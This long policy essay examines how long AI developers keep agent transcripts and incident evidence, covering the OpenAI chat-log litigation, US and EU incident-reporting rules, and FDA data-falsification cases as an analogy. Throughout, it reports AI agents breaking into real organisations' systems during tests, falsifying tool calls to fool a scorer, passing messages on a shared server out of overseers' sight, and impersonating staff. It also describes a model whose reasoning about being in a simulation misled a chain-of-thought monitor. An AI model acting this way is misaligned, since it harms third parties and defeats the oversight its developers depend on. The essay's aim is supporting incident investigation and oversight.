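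OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats lasted about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which both sides negotiated, ended it on September 26. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the output of accounts linked to more than 80 web domains that the publishers had named, most of them apparently news sites. OpenAI says the remaining data runs from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team can access it. The data probably starts in April because chats that users deleted in the month before the order had not yet been erased.

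### What happened to the chats OpenAI kept

The larger loss of privacy came from chats that OpenAI kept in ordinary storage. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations and eventually accepted 20 million. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. Ground News' *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports that the publishers prevailed. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) describes another order, from March 2026, covering 88 million logs.

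PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found only 24 outputs that copied articles verbatim in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. The publishers' claims may extend beyond verbatim copying, but even their highest estimate of relevant chats was 0.006%, or 1,200. Well over 19.9 million of the chats therefore had no particular bearing on the claims. An AI company that keeps everything for incident investigators can expect litigants to ask for it too.

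The publishers are still dissatisfied with what they received. In July 2026, they asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, for hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs. They also said compression had made tens of billions of logs "functionally unavailable", according to MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) reports that Wang told both sides to propose a schedule for their replies.

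These are one side's allegations, but they point to a weakness in any rule that specifies only how long a company must keep its logs. The company could comply and still leave investigators with files that nobody can search in a reasonable time.

### What a 30-day limit would have erased

The best argument for longer retention is that developers can take months to notice an incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of transcripts from 141,006 runs of the company's own hacking tests. The review began on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. By the next day, Anthropic had found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, in some cases as early as April. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given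 them access. None of the three organisations had detected the intrusions.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a group of runs that the earlier search had missed, which included a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

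The table shows what investigators would have had if each developer had erased every transcript after a fixed period. Each age is the time from the event to the day the developer found it.

| Event | Found | Age when found | 30-day limit | 90-day limit | 180-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Claude intrusion, January | August | 6 to 8 months | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Earliest of the other Claude intrusions, April | July 24 | 85 to 114 days | Lost | Lost, unless it happened in the last days of April | Kept |
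| OpenAI agent's message-board post, May 12 | June 27, when responders learned of the board | 46 days | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, July 9–13 | July 20 | 7 to 11 days | Kept | Kept | Kept |

This suggests that a retention period that seems reasonable for chats would be far too short for tests. It does not show what either company would have deleted, because OpenAI's 30-day periods apply to customers' text and not to its own tests.

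Investigators also need records to last until they finish their work. The outside researchers finished their visits to OpenAI on August 16. By then, a 30-day retention limit would have erased all records from before July 17, including those of the whole attack on Hugging Face, unless someone had stopped the deletion.

Anthropic's account changed as it studied the transcripts further. On July 30, it judged the three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because Claude had written in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. By September 9, Anthropic had re-run the models from points partway through the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking even as the signs that its surroundings were real became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models were reckless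 and tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. It could not have done this work if it had kept only a summary of each run after July.

The privacy objection is weak for these runs. All of them were internal tests on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's customer data, though some reached other people's data. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 took a security company's credentials after uploading a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The transcripts may well contain some of this material, and Anthropic has withheld most of them to protect the victims. That is a good reason to restrict access, but deleting the transcripts would destroy the best evidence of what the victims lost.

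### Longer periods for tests, shorter ones for chats

The fight over ChatGPT logs concerned customers' conversations, while Anthropic's discoveries came from internal tests. A developer could reasonably treat the two differently. For example, it might keep records of every internal test for two years and erase ordinary chats 30 days after the user deletes them, unless the law requires keeping them longer. It might keep records of customers' agents with access to payments or production databases for perhaps six months. One year would have been enough for every event in the table, and a second year would leave time to investigate.

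The main loss would be evidence about incidents in ordinary use. This matters little if the harm is obvious, because a company whose database disappears will know within hours and can ask for the provider's logs while they still exist. But an agent that follows hidden instructions in an email and leaks a document may leave no visible damage. If the victim learns of the leak four months later, the provider will have deleted its copy of the email as the model received it.

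Developers might also put a run in the wrong tier. Anthropic observes that a hacking test may look low-risk because all its targets are fictional. A developer grading tests by apparent danger could easily have given these runs the shortest retention period. Keeping all internal runs for the same length of time avoids that judgement. It also seems feasible, since Anthropic had 481 million transcripts to search.

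### Holds triggered by an alert

A firm can also keep a short default retention period but issue a preservation hold, an order to stop routine deletion, as soon as something looks wrong. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan advise firms to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. A firm with such controls can save the relevant records without keeping everyone's.

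A hold cannot recover deleted records. The May 2025 order came more than 16 months after the Times sued, and it covered only chats that OpenAI had not yet erased. At Anthropic, no alert went off in the months before the July review, so a policy of holds with a 30-day default would have preserved no records from April.

Better monitoring would help, but it may help least in the worst cases. After the incidents, Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's chain of thought after a run. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most concerning. In that case, the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, did reliably catch this behaviour.

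People can also dismiss an alert that later proves important, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on June 27. The hold would therefore be safer if it started automatically, covered other runs in the same environment, and continued even if the first responder saw nothing wrong. A serious incident at another company, like the one that prompted Anthropic's review, could also trigger a hold.

### Keeping hashes or metadata without the text

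A developer could delete the text of a run and keep only its hash. If the customer still had a transcript, an investigator could check it against the hash, but could not recover a lost transcript. Investigators also could not search hashes for signs of an incident that nobody yet suspects.

It would be more useful to also keep some metadata, such as the model version, times, tool names and the addresses the agent contacted. Anthropic's first scan looked for public internet addresses, so a list of them might have supported that step, but not the second, in which Claude read the flagged transcripts to see what the agent had done there. Investigators would also lose the agent's reasoning and the files it read, which provide most of the evidence for whether a file was misleading or the agent misread it. Metadata can also be sensitive, since a web address can reveal what someone was searching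 for.

### Locking the text and destroying the key

Encryption lets a company keep the full text without being able to read it on its own. The harness encrypts each transcript with a public key, which can lock a file but not open it. The company splits the matching private key among several parties and erases the original key.

A company can use a straight line to split a private key. Suppose the key is 7. The company picks a random slope, such as 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It keeps the point (1, 10), gives (2, 13) to an outside auditor, and gives (3, 16) to a body that represents users. Any two of them can recover the key by drawing the line through their points and seeing where it crosses the vertical axis. One point alone doesn't reveal the key, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems apply the same principle with enormous numbers and a special form of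 arithmetic.

A thief who copied the locked transcripts would need two of the three shares to read them. A court could still order the holders to combine their shares, so this protects better against theft than against lawsuits. It also doesn't satisfy a user who wanted the text deleted.

An investigator loses the ability to search the records without a specific suspicion. Anthropic had no evidence against any particular run when it opened 141,006 of them on July 23. An auditor who released a share of the key only after proof of an incident would have had to refuse, and the intrusions would have stayed hidden. The company could run its monitors before locking the text, but they would check only for problems that someone had already thought of. Ordinary access controls with a log of every reader are probably better for internal tests. Split keys make more sense for customers' transcripts,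 where the privacy risk is greater and a complaint will often identify the run.

The last compromise, destroying a key, makes text unreadable when the company cannot physically erase it. Storage that blocks deletion protects a log from tampering but also prevents the company from honouring a user's deletion request. If the company encrypts each user's text under a separate key, it can destroy that key and leave the unreadable file in place. The hash tree's proofs still work if the tree covers the encrypted files.

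Once the company destroys an encryption key, the investigator can never recover the text and has only the file's size, position and time. A dishonest employee could also destroy a key to hide an incident and claim that a user had requested it. The company would need to log who destroyed each key, when and why, and delay the destruction long enough for a preservation hold to stop it.

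## Legal duties and voluntary practice in preserving evidence

Developers can mostly decide for themselves how long to keep an agent's transcripts, because the laws on frontier AI deal mainly with reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes reporting systems as a way for companies, users and victims to pass information to the institutions that oversee AI. The company in the database case could report the incident by sending a regulator one paragraph about the deletion, even if it had already erased the transcript that a regulator who doubted the report would want to see.

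### The American state laws

Three US states have laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the laws don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says the reports must include little more than the date and a brief summary.

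California's SB 53 sets one retention period. A developer that blacks out sensitive passages in the safety documents it publishes must keep the full text for five years. A regulator could use that text to learn what the developer had planned, but not what an agent did. New York's legislature first passed a stricter rule that would have required large developers to keep records of their safety tests for as long as they deployed a model and for five years afterwards, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. The state later rewrote the act along the lines of California's law.

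American companies also have a general duty to preserve evidence once they reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. The website Failure First argues that this duty covers a model's stored reasoning, since the federal rules on evidence extend to electronic data of every kind. A court can penalise a company that deletes a transcript after a customer threatens to sue. But the duty applies only to records that exist, so a company does not breach it if its harness never saved a transcript.

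### The European rules

The EU's AI Act does more to ensure that records exist, but its most detailed rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months.

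These duties do not apply yet. ComplexDiscovery reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists. For systems built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028.

Article 12 specifies log fields only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result. For other systems, the article states what the logs are for, such as spotting risks, and lets the provider decide what they contain. A coding agent that works on a company's database is probably not high-risk under the Act, so none of this would have applied to the deletion.

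Under Article 73, a provider must investigate a serious incident involving one of its high-risk systems. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. For example, it could not rewrite the system prompt without informing them first. The article probably has little effect until the high-risk rules begin to apply.

A rule that takes effect after an incident also can't save what the harness discarded during the run. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* advises investigators to ask what "context compaction" destroyed. When an agent's text grows too long for the model to take in, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. In the database case, the replaced text might include the file that described the customer data as test data.

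Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including frontier developers, to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The article sets no retention period, but one is included in the EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, signatories report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks. They deliver a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident and keep all related documentation for at least five years. The report must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause.

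The five-year rule leaves room for argument about what counts as documentation. A company could keep its analysis of an incident but delete the transcripts behind it, claiming they were only raw material. An investigator who suspected the analysis was wrong would then have nothing to check it against.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must keep | For how long | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Full text of safety documents they publish with redactions | 5 years | In force |
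| RAISE Act (New York), SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers | No specified evidence from incidents | No period for such evidence | From the start of 2027 |
| US duty to preserve evidence | Anyone who reasonably anticipates a lawsuit | Relevant records they already have | Until the dispute ends | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | At least 6 months | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
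| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | At least 6 months | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Relevant information about serious incidents | No stated period | In force |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Companies that sign it | Documentation of serious incidents | At least 5 years | Voluntary |
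| EU code of practice, transparency chapter | Companies that sign it | Earlier versions of a model's technical documentation | Until 10 years after the model's release | Voluntary |

### The July breach under these rules

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

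Arnold and Llerena explain why it might. The three state laws share the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

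When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The falsified tool calls that became known in August strengthen the case for deception, although the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, and the question of catastrophic risk remains open. A regulator needed the transcripts to judge whether the law applied, but OpenAI had no legal reason to keep them. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that reporting should produce the information needed to assess an incident rather than depend on someone already having it.

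OpenAI notified the European authorities, but LawAI doubts in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act's wording clearly required this. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, and the only result that plausibly fits is "serious harm to property", which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document is binding. LawAI thinks they cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, partly because their examples include "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment.

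A second difficulty is that the Act covers models on the EU market, whereas the internal model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. LawAI thinks the incident probably still falls within the Act because it also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, two days before agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines. Once one model triggers the duty to report, the report has to include every model that played a significant part. The duty might not apply to an attack by unreleased models alone.

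OpenAI has been less forthcoming about other incidents. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI reports that OpenAI did not notify the AI Office of the incident and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

If the code's five-year rule applies, OpenAI has to keep its documentation of the July attack until at least July 2031. It is less clear whether the rule covers the messages agents posted between May and early July, before the attack. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to keep any of these records. OpenAI probably did have to keep them once it could foresee lawsuits, but that may not have been until July 20.

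### The case for a legal duty

Kara argues that voluntary investigations have produced useful lessons but left important questions unanswered because of their limited scope. The brief recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and that independent investigators examine the serious ones. Two of its seven recommendations deal with records. One would require developers to make it easier to tell which agent did what, and the other would specify in law the data they must preserve.

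A specific list would close the gap that LaRoche describes and settle the argument over "documentation". It could start with the fields in the model log entry for the database case. The July investigation suggests three additions:

- a copy of any shared server the agents used, made before staff clean it up
- the credentials that each run held
- every alert about the behaviour, with the names of the people who received it and what they decided.

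In 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA proposed a rule that would require operators of critical infrastructure to keep relevant log entries, memory captures, network data and forensic reports for at least two years after reporting an attack. A similar rule for AI would also have to include the model's inputs and reasoning, which cybersecurity rules were not written to cover.

A California executive order has put SB 53 under review, and LawAI has proposed changes to the law. Under its proposal, developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. The state's Office of Emergency Services could compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, and examine the systems with outside experts. According to LawAI, SB 53 does not currently let the office demand a technical investigation or even a follow-up report.

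The event that triggers such a duty matters more than the number of years records must be kept. On June 27, OpenAI's staff learned that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. Nobody outside the company had been harmed, so a duty that depended on harm would not have applied. LawAI would make an incident reportable whenever a model circumvents its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. Under that definition, the duty to preserve would have started on June 27, nine days before the old messages disappeared from the board.

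LawAI would also apply the duty to every model a frontier developer builds. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and no public data confirms that OpenAI's internal model exceeded that threshold. If the duty had the same limit, a developer could run a dangerous test on a smaller model without having to keep the results.

### The case for voluntary practice

Voluntary standards can appear much faster than legal duties. The EU adopted its log-keeping duties in 2024, and none will apply before December 2027. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) came out on October 16, three months after the breach. It sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls *Key Practices* the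 federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in AI tests.

The fifth practice is to "collect, retain, and analyze evidence". Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the guidance calls for developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did, analyse the root cause, and write an after-action report. The guidance is voluntary and goes well beyond what the state laws require.

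Under the guidance, developers should also route any network access through a monitored gateway, which would give them a record outside the agent's control. They should use single-use infrastructure where possible, so that agents can't leave things behind for each other. This is sensible security, but deleting a machine after each run also deletes its logs unless the developer has already copied them elsewhere.

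The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls or policies. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A developer therefore can't classify an incident without a record of everything the agent read. If an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, the instruction to send it might have been on a web page the agent opened an hour earlier. Without a record of that page, the developer might mistake an attack for an agent acting on its own.

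NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to keep changing how developers carry out the practices, but a statute is harder to revise. If a 2024 law had listed the records to keep, it might well have left out messages between agents, which turned out to be essential evidence in July. Lawmakers could partly avoid this problem by letting an agency update the list, as LawAI suggests for the categories of reportable incident.

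In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance is addressed mainly to organisations that train and test agents, but a company that an agent breaks into also needs advice on evidence. In July, much of Hugging Face's best evidence came from logs that its staff retrieved during the attack.

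The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes the industry's case for keeping much incident reporting voluntary. The forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The brief argues that companies share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It proposes limiting mandatory reports to precisely defined incidents and leaving near misses to voluntary channels, because too many minor reports could hide the serious ones. It also warns that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have found the root cause by then.

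Those arguments are reasonable for reports but hardly apply to keeping records. Storing logs doesn't flood a regulator, and a company can save a transcript before it understands the cause. A duty to preserve evidence would make slower reporting safer, because investigators would lose less evidence during the delay. The brief contains no standard for logs or how long to keep them.

### Two reports from November 2026

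The best example of voluntary candour comes from two small organisations. In October, Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Neely (2026) writes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that the agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for benchmark answers that did not exist. They looked for hidden parts of the site, tried to attack its database and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they twice recognised it as a copy, found the real site's numerical address and went back.

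Epoch AI and Trajectory published reports on the same day in November, though no regulator required either to. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events and states that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory's report describes the organisation's own failures, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. A company seems unlikely to volunteer that detail in a statutory report that calls for a "short and plain" description.

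Epoch also proposed that companies testing agents should, at minimum, get informed consent beforehand, monitor actively during the test, and report fully afterwards. None of these standards directly requires a company to keep logs, but it could hardly report fully without them. With reports from both sides, readers can compare the tester's account of what its agents did with the website owner's account of what reached its servers.

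Neely compares the reports to the work of Lloyd's Register, which inspected ships for insurers long before governments regulated them, and of Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers funded in 1894 to test electrical devices. In both cases, private standards preceded regulation. Neely concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that the organisations behind them had reputational reasons to be open. Neely believes they stayed honest because each knew the other would publish.

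That pressure exists only when the victim knows about the incident. None of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had detected the intrusions, so Anthropic could have said nothing with little risk of being contradicted. It deserves credit for disclosing them, but nobody can say how many similar incidents other developers have found and not disclosed. Kara notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent research, government testers, the companies that agents breached, and the developers themselves.

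Companies seem to disclose more once the subject becomes public. In September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer describes another case, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay.

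A promise to report promptly does not help much if the developer takes two months to notice the incident. Speed can also make a search less complete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's first search for intrusions, which missed the fourth, relied on AI agents partly because the company wanted to disclose quickly. Anthropic could correct the mistake because it had kept the transcripts.

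### Would safe harbours bring earlier reports?

Hoefer points out that a candid report would help a plaintiff or prosecutor against the company that wrote it, because it may set out what failed, when the company discovered the failure and what its engineers knew. A safe harbour would protect the company from some of the legal consequences of reporting. Kolt and Brass proposed one for AI developers in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), and Kara recommends a pilot.

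Under the EU's code of practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that the EU could go further and shield those who report incidents from sanctions, as aviation regulators do. In a softer version that would need no new law, the AI Office could announce that it will presume good faith in developers that report all their incidents, and focus on monitoring them instead of fining them.

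The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), by contrast, treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for other rules on frontier AI. A company that could escape liability by reporting an incident would have less reason to prevent it.

Much of this disagreement depends on what the safe harbour protects. A 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure bars litigants from using a company's report to the government as evidence, but leaves the underlying records available to them. An AI law could do the same. Under such a law, Hugging Face could not have used OpenAI's report in court, but it could still have demanded the transcripts. If the protection extended to the transcripts, a company could shield its most damaging files from litigants by attaching them to a report.

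A safe harbour could also depend on preserving the evidence. A developer would lose its protection if it deleted the relevant transcripts after the first alert, or if it reported the incident more than, say, ten days after discovering it. The regulator would need the alert records to establish the date of discovery. Without them, OpenAI could have dated its discovery of the July attack to July 20 and not mentioned the June 27 alert about the message board.

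Even a well-designed safe harbour might not change much at the largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported embarrassing incidents without one, and a company that stays silent may fear bad publicity or the loss of customers more than a fine. The case for a safe harbour is stronger at less forthcoming companies. Arnold and Llerena note that while reporting remains voluntary, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. A safe harbour would reduce that disadvantage, although a legal duty on every developer would do so more directly.

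### Would a duty to keep records discourage making them?

A company that must keep every record it makes has a reason to make fewer. It could stop saving chains of thought, use temporary machines whose logs disappear with them, or discuss alerts by phone. The general duty to preserve evidence strengthens this incentive, because it doesn't cover records that a company never made.

Reporting rules already create a similar incentive. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they choose which assessments to conduct. LawAI points out that a developer can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing the risk less thoroughly. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the assessments, and LawAI wants developers to be required to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

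The same solution would work for logs. The law would specify which records a developer must create and how long to keep them, as drug regulators do with batch records. A developer that ran a hacking test without saving transcripts would then break the rule on the day of the test, whether or not anything went wrong. Article 12 takes this approach for high-risk systems, but no comparable rule covers a frontier developer's internal tests.

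The danger is probably smaller for transcripts than for what people write. Developers use transcripts to find bugs, check test results and improve their models, so they would lose a lot by not making them. Anthropic kept its test transcripts although no law required it to. An engineer gains much less from writing down that an alert looked serious, especially if a court might read the note years later. A rule could require the on-call engineer to record each alert and the reason for dismissing it, but it could not ensure that the recorded reason was the real one.

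## Whether written rules produce honest records: evidence from FDA warning letters

Drug companies in the United States already must record why they rejected a failed test, and some have given reasons that don't hold up. The FDA publishes its warning letters accusing them of this, so outsiders can see how well-established record rules work when people have something to hide.

### From an inspection to a court order

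FDA inspectors visit a factory, read its records and list any problems on Form 483, which they give to the firm. These observations are not the agency's final decision, and the firm can dispute them or explain how it will fix them. If the agency finds the problems serious and the reply inadequate, it can send a warning letter. The firm then has 15 working days to respond.

FDA asks a great deal of companies in these letters. *Warning Letter 320-23-20* (2023), sent to the Indian manufacturer Intas Pharmaceuticals, requests an independent review of every failed test result for US products that the plant had invalidated over three years. It also requests a list of each employee's permissions on every computer system, and interviews with current and former staff, preferably conducted by an outsider. Intas had to state whether the people responsible for the false data could still influence its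 records.

Firms comply with a warning letter because of what the FDA can do next, since the letter itself does not fine anyone, close a factory or order a recall. The FDA can withhold approval of new drugs from the site. It can also put a foreign plant on an import alert, which lets officials turn away its products because of how the plant operates, without finding a fault in the shipment. The FDA had already placed the Intas plant on import alert eight weeks before it sent the letter.

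In the worst cases, the Justice Department can ask a court for an injunction. If the firm agrees to the terms, the court issues them as an order called a consent decree. A firm that breaks the order faces a charge of contempt.

The FDA's need to keep medicines available limits how strictly it can enforce its rules. The letter asks Intas to contact the agency before doing anything likely to disrupt supply. A regulator that wanted to suspend a widely used AI model because of bad records would probably face similar pressure to keep it available.

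### Able Laboratories: six years of false results

Able Laboratories made generic drugs in New Jersey. Its sales nearly doubled between 2002 and 2004, to more than $103 million. The company attributed the growth largely to new FDA approvals, according to a complaint by the US securities regulator (SEC, 2007).

When a sample failed a test, Able's chemists routinely retested it or reprocessed the data until it passed, and reported only the passing result. The Form 483 that the FDA (2005) gave the company describes staff cutting and pasting chromatograms (the charts a chromatography instrument produces), swapping vials and changing the recorded weights of samples.

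Lowering a sample's recorded weight raises the test result because the chemist uses the weight to calculate how much drug the sample should contain. Suppose 1,000 mg of powdered tablet should contain 100 mg of the drug and the instrument measures 90 mg, a result of 90%. If the chemist changes the recorded weight to 920 mg, the expected amount falls to 92 mg and the result rises to about 98%.

McDowall (2025), in *Able Laboratories Fraud Case*, gives a more extreme example. Tablets of atenolol, a heart drug, had to release at least 90% of the drug in a dissolution test, and one result was changed from 30.9% to 102.8%.

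The U.S. Department of Justice, in a criminal charge against one of Able's managers, says the conspiracy ran from about 1999 to May 2005. Able had passed several FDA inspections before anyone discovered it. McDowall blames the inspectors' focus on paper records, which looked adequate.

Accounts differ on who exposed the fraud. McDowall credits a whistleblower whose tip led four inspectors to visit on May 2, 2005. Able announced on May 19 that its own internal review had found departures from laboratory procedure. Both may be true, but the inspectors had already been on site for 17 days, so the company's review does not explain why they came.

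The inspectors could prove the fraud because Able's chromatography software had an audit trail that nobody could switch off. The trail recorded the changes, and many of the failed results were still in the electronic files. The quality staff were responsible for catching such fraud but had not been reviewing the trail. McDowall considers this the first time the FDA cited a firm for failing to review an audit trail.

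Able recalled all 3,184 batches of its drugs. Its share price fell 75% in one day. The company filed for bankruptcy in July and never reopened. Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007) reports that six people from the quality control department had pleaded guilty by that August. In their plea agreements, they described a "secret project, directed by the highest levels of the company". According to the SEC's (2007) announcement of the case, Shashikant Shah, the vice president for quality, had made $909,000 by selling shares while he knew about the false testing. He went to prison for 18 months.

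The FDA then rewrote its programme for inspecting factories before it approves a drug, and made auditing data integrity one of the programme's three objectives. The new version took effect in May 2012, seven years after the inspection.

### Ranbaxy: false dates, corrected and sent again

Drug companies use stability tests to find out how long a medicine keeps its quality. They store samples at a set temperature and humidity and test them at intervals, such as after three, six and nine months. In February 2006, FDA inspectors found hundreds of these samples in refrigerators at a plant in Paonta Sahib, India, owned by the generic drug manufacturer Ranbaxy. Ranbaxy had not told the agency that the samples were refrigerated. Cold usually slows decay, so a refrigerated sample can make a drug look more stable than it would be in a patient's cupboard.

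The FDA sent a warning letter that June. In August, Ranbaxy replied with corrected dates for some of its tests. Staff had done some of them months later than the company had reported, and had done tests that were supposed to be months apart on the same day or within a few days. The FDA (2009) wrote in a later letter that Ranbaxy then put the false dates for two of the drugs into its next annual reports, even though it had already sent the agency the correct ones.

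An audit that Ranbaxy submitted in 2007 found 2,257 errors in the test dates of pending applications alone. When the FDA compared two sets of corrected reports for the same batches of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, it found that they disagreed on some dates and results. Only one set mentioned the refrigerators. Both sets recorded that three people had prepared, checked and approved the reports.

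In March 2008, inspectors at another unit of the site found batch records signed or initialled by employees who had not been in the building on those dates. The signatures were supposed to show that one person had carried out a step and another had verified it. The inspectors could not have detected the problem from the records alone and needed separate evidence of who had been at work.

The FDA put drugs from two Ranbaxy plants on import alert that September. In February 2009, it suspended its normal review of applications that relied on data from Paonta Sahib. A consent decree followed in January 2012. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* describes backdated tests and results "for which no test samples existed". The decree required Ranbaxy to withdraw any application that contained false data, set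 up an office of data reliability, and hire an outside expert and auditor.

In May 2013, Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) calls this the largest drug safety settlement with a generic manufacturer up to then. According to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013), the parent company said that the conduct was several years old and that its current management had cooperated fully.

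According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*, consultants hired by Ranbaxy warned it in 2003 and 2005 about violations at its plants. Ranbaxy also knew in January 2003 that a batch of an acne drug had failed a stability test, but kept distributing the batch in the United States for 13 months.

Ranbaxy's guilty plea did not end its violations either. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists violations of the decree at two more plants, in September 2013 and January 2014. Sun Pharma later bought Ranbaxy and received a non-compliance letter about one of those plants in May 2023. The list gives no details, so these later violations may not have involved false records.

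### Intas: torn paper and identical numbers

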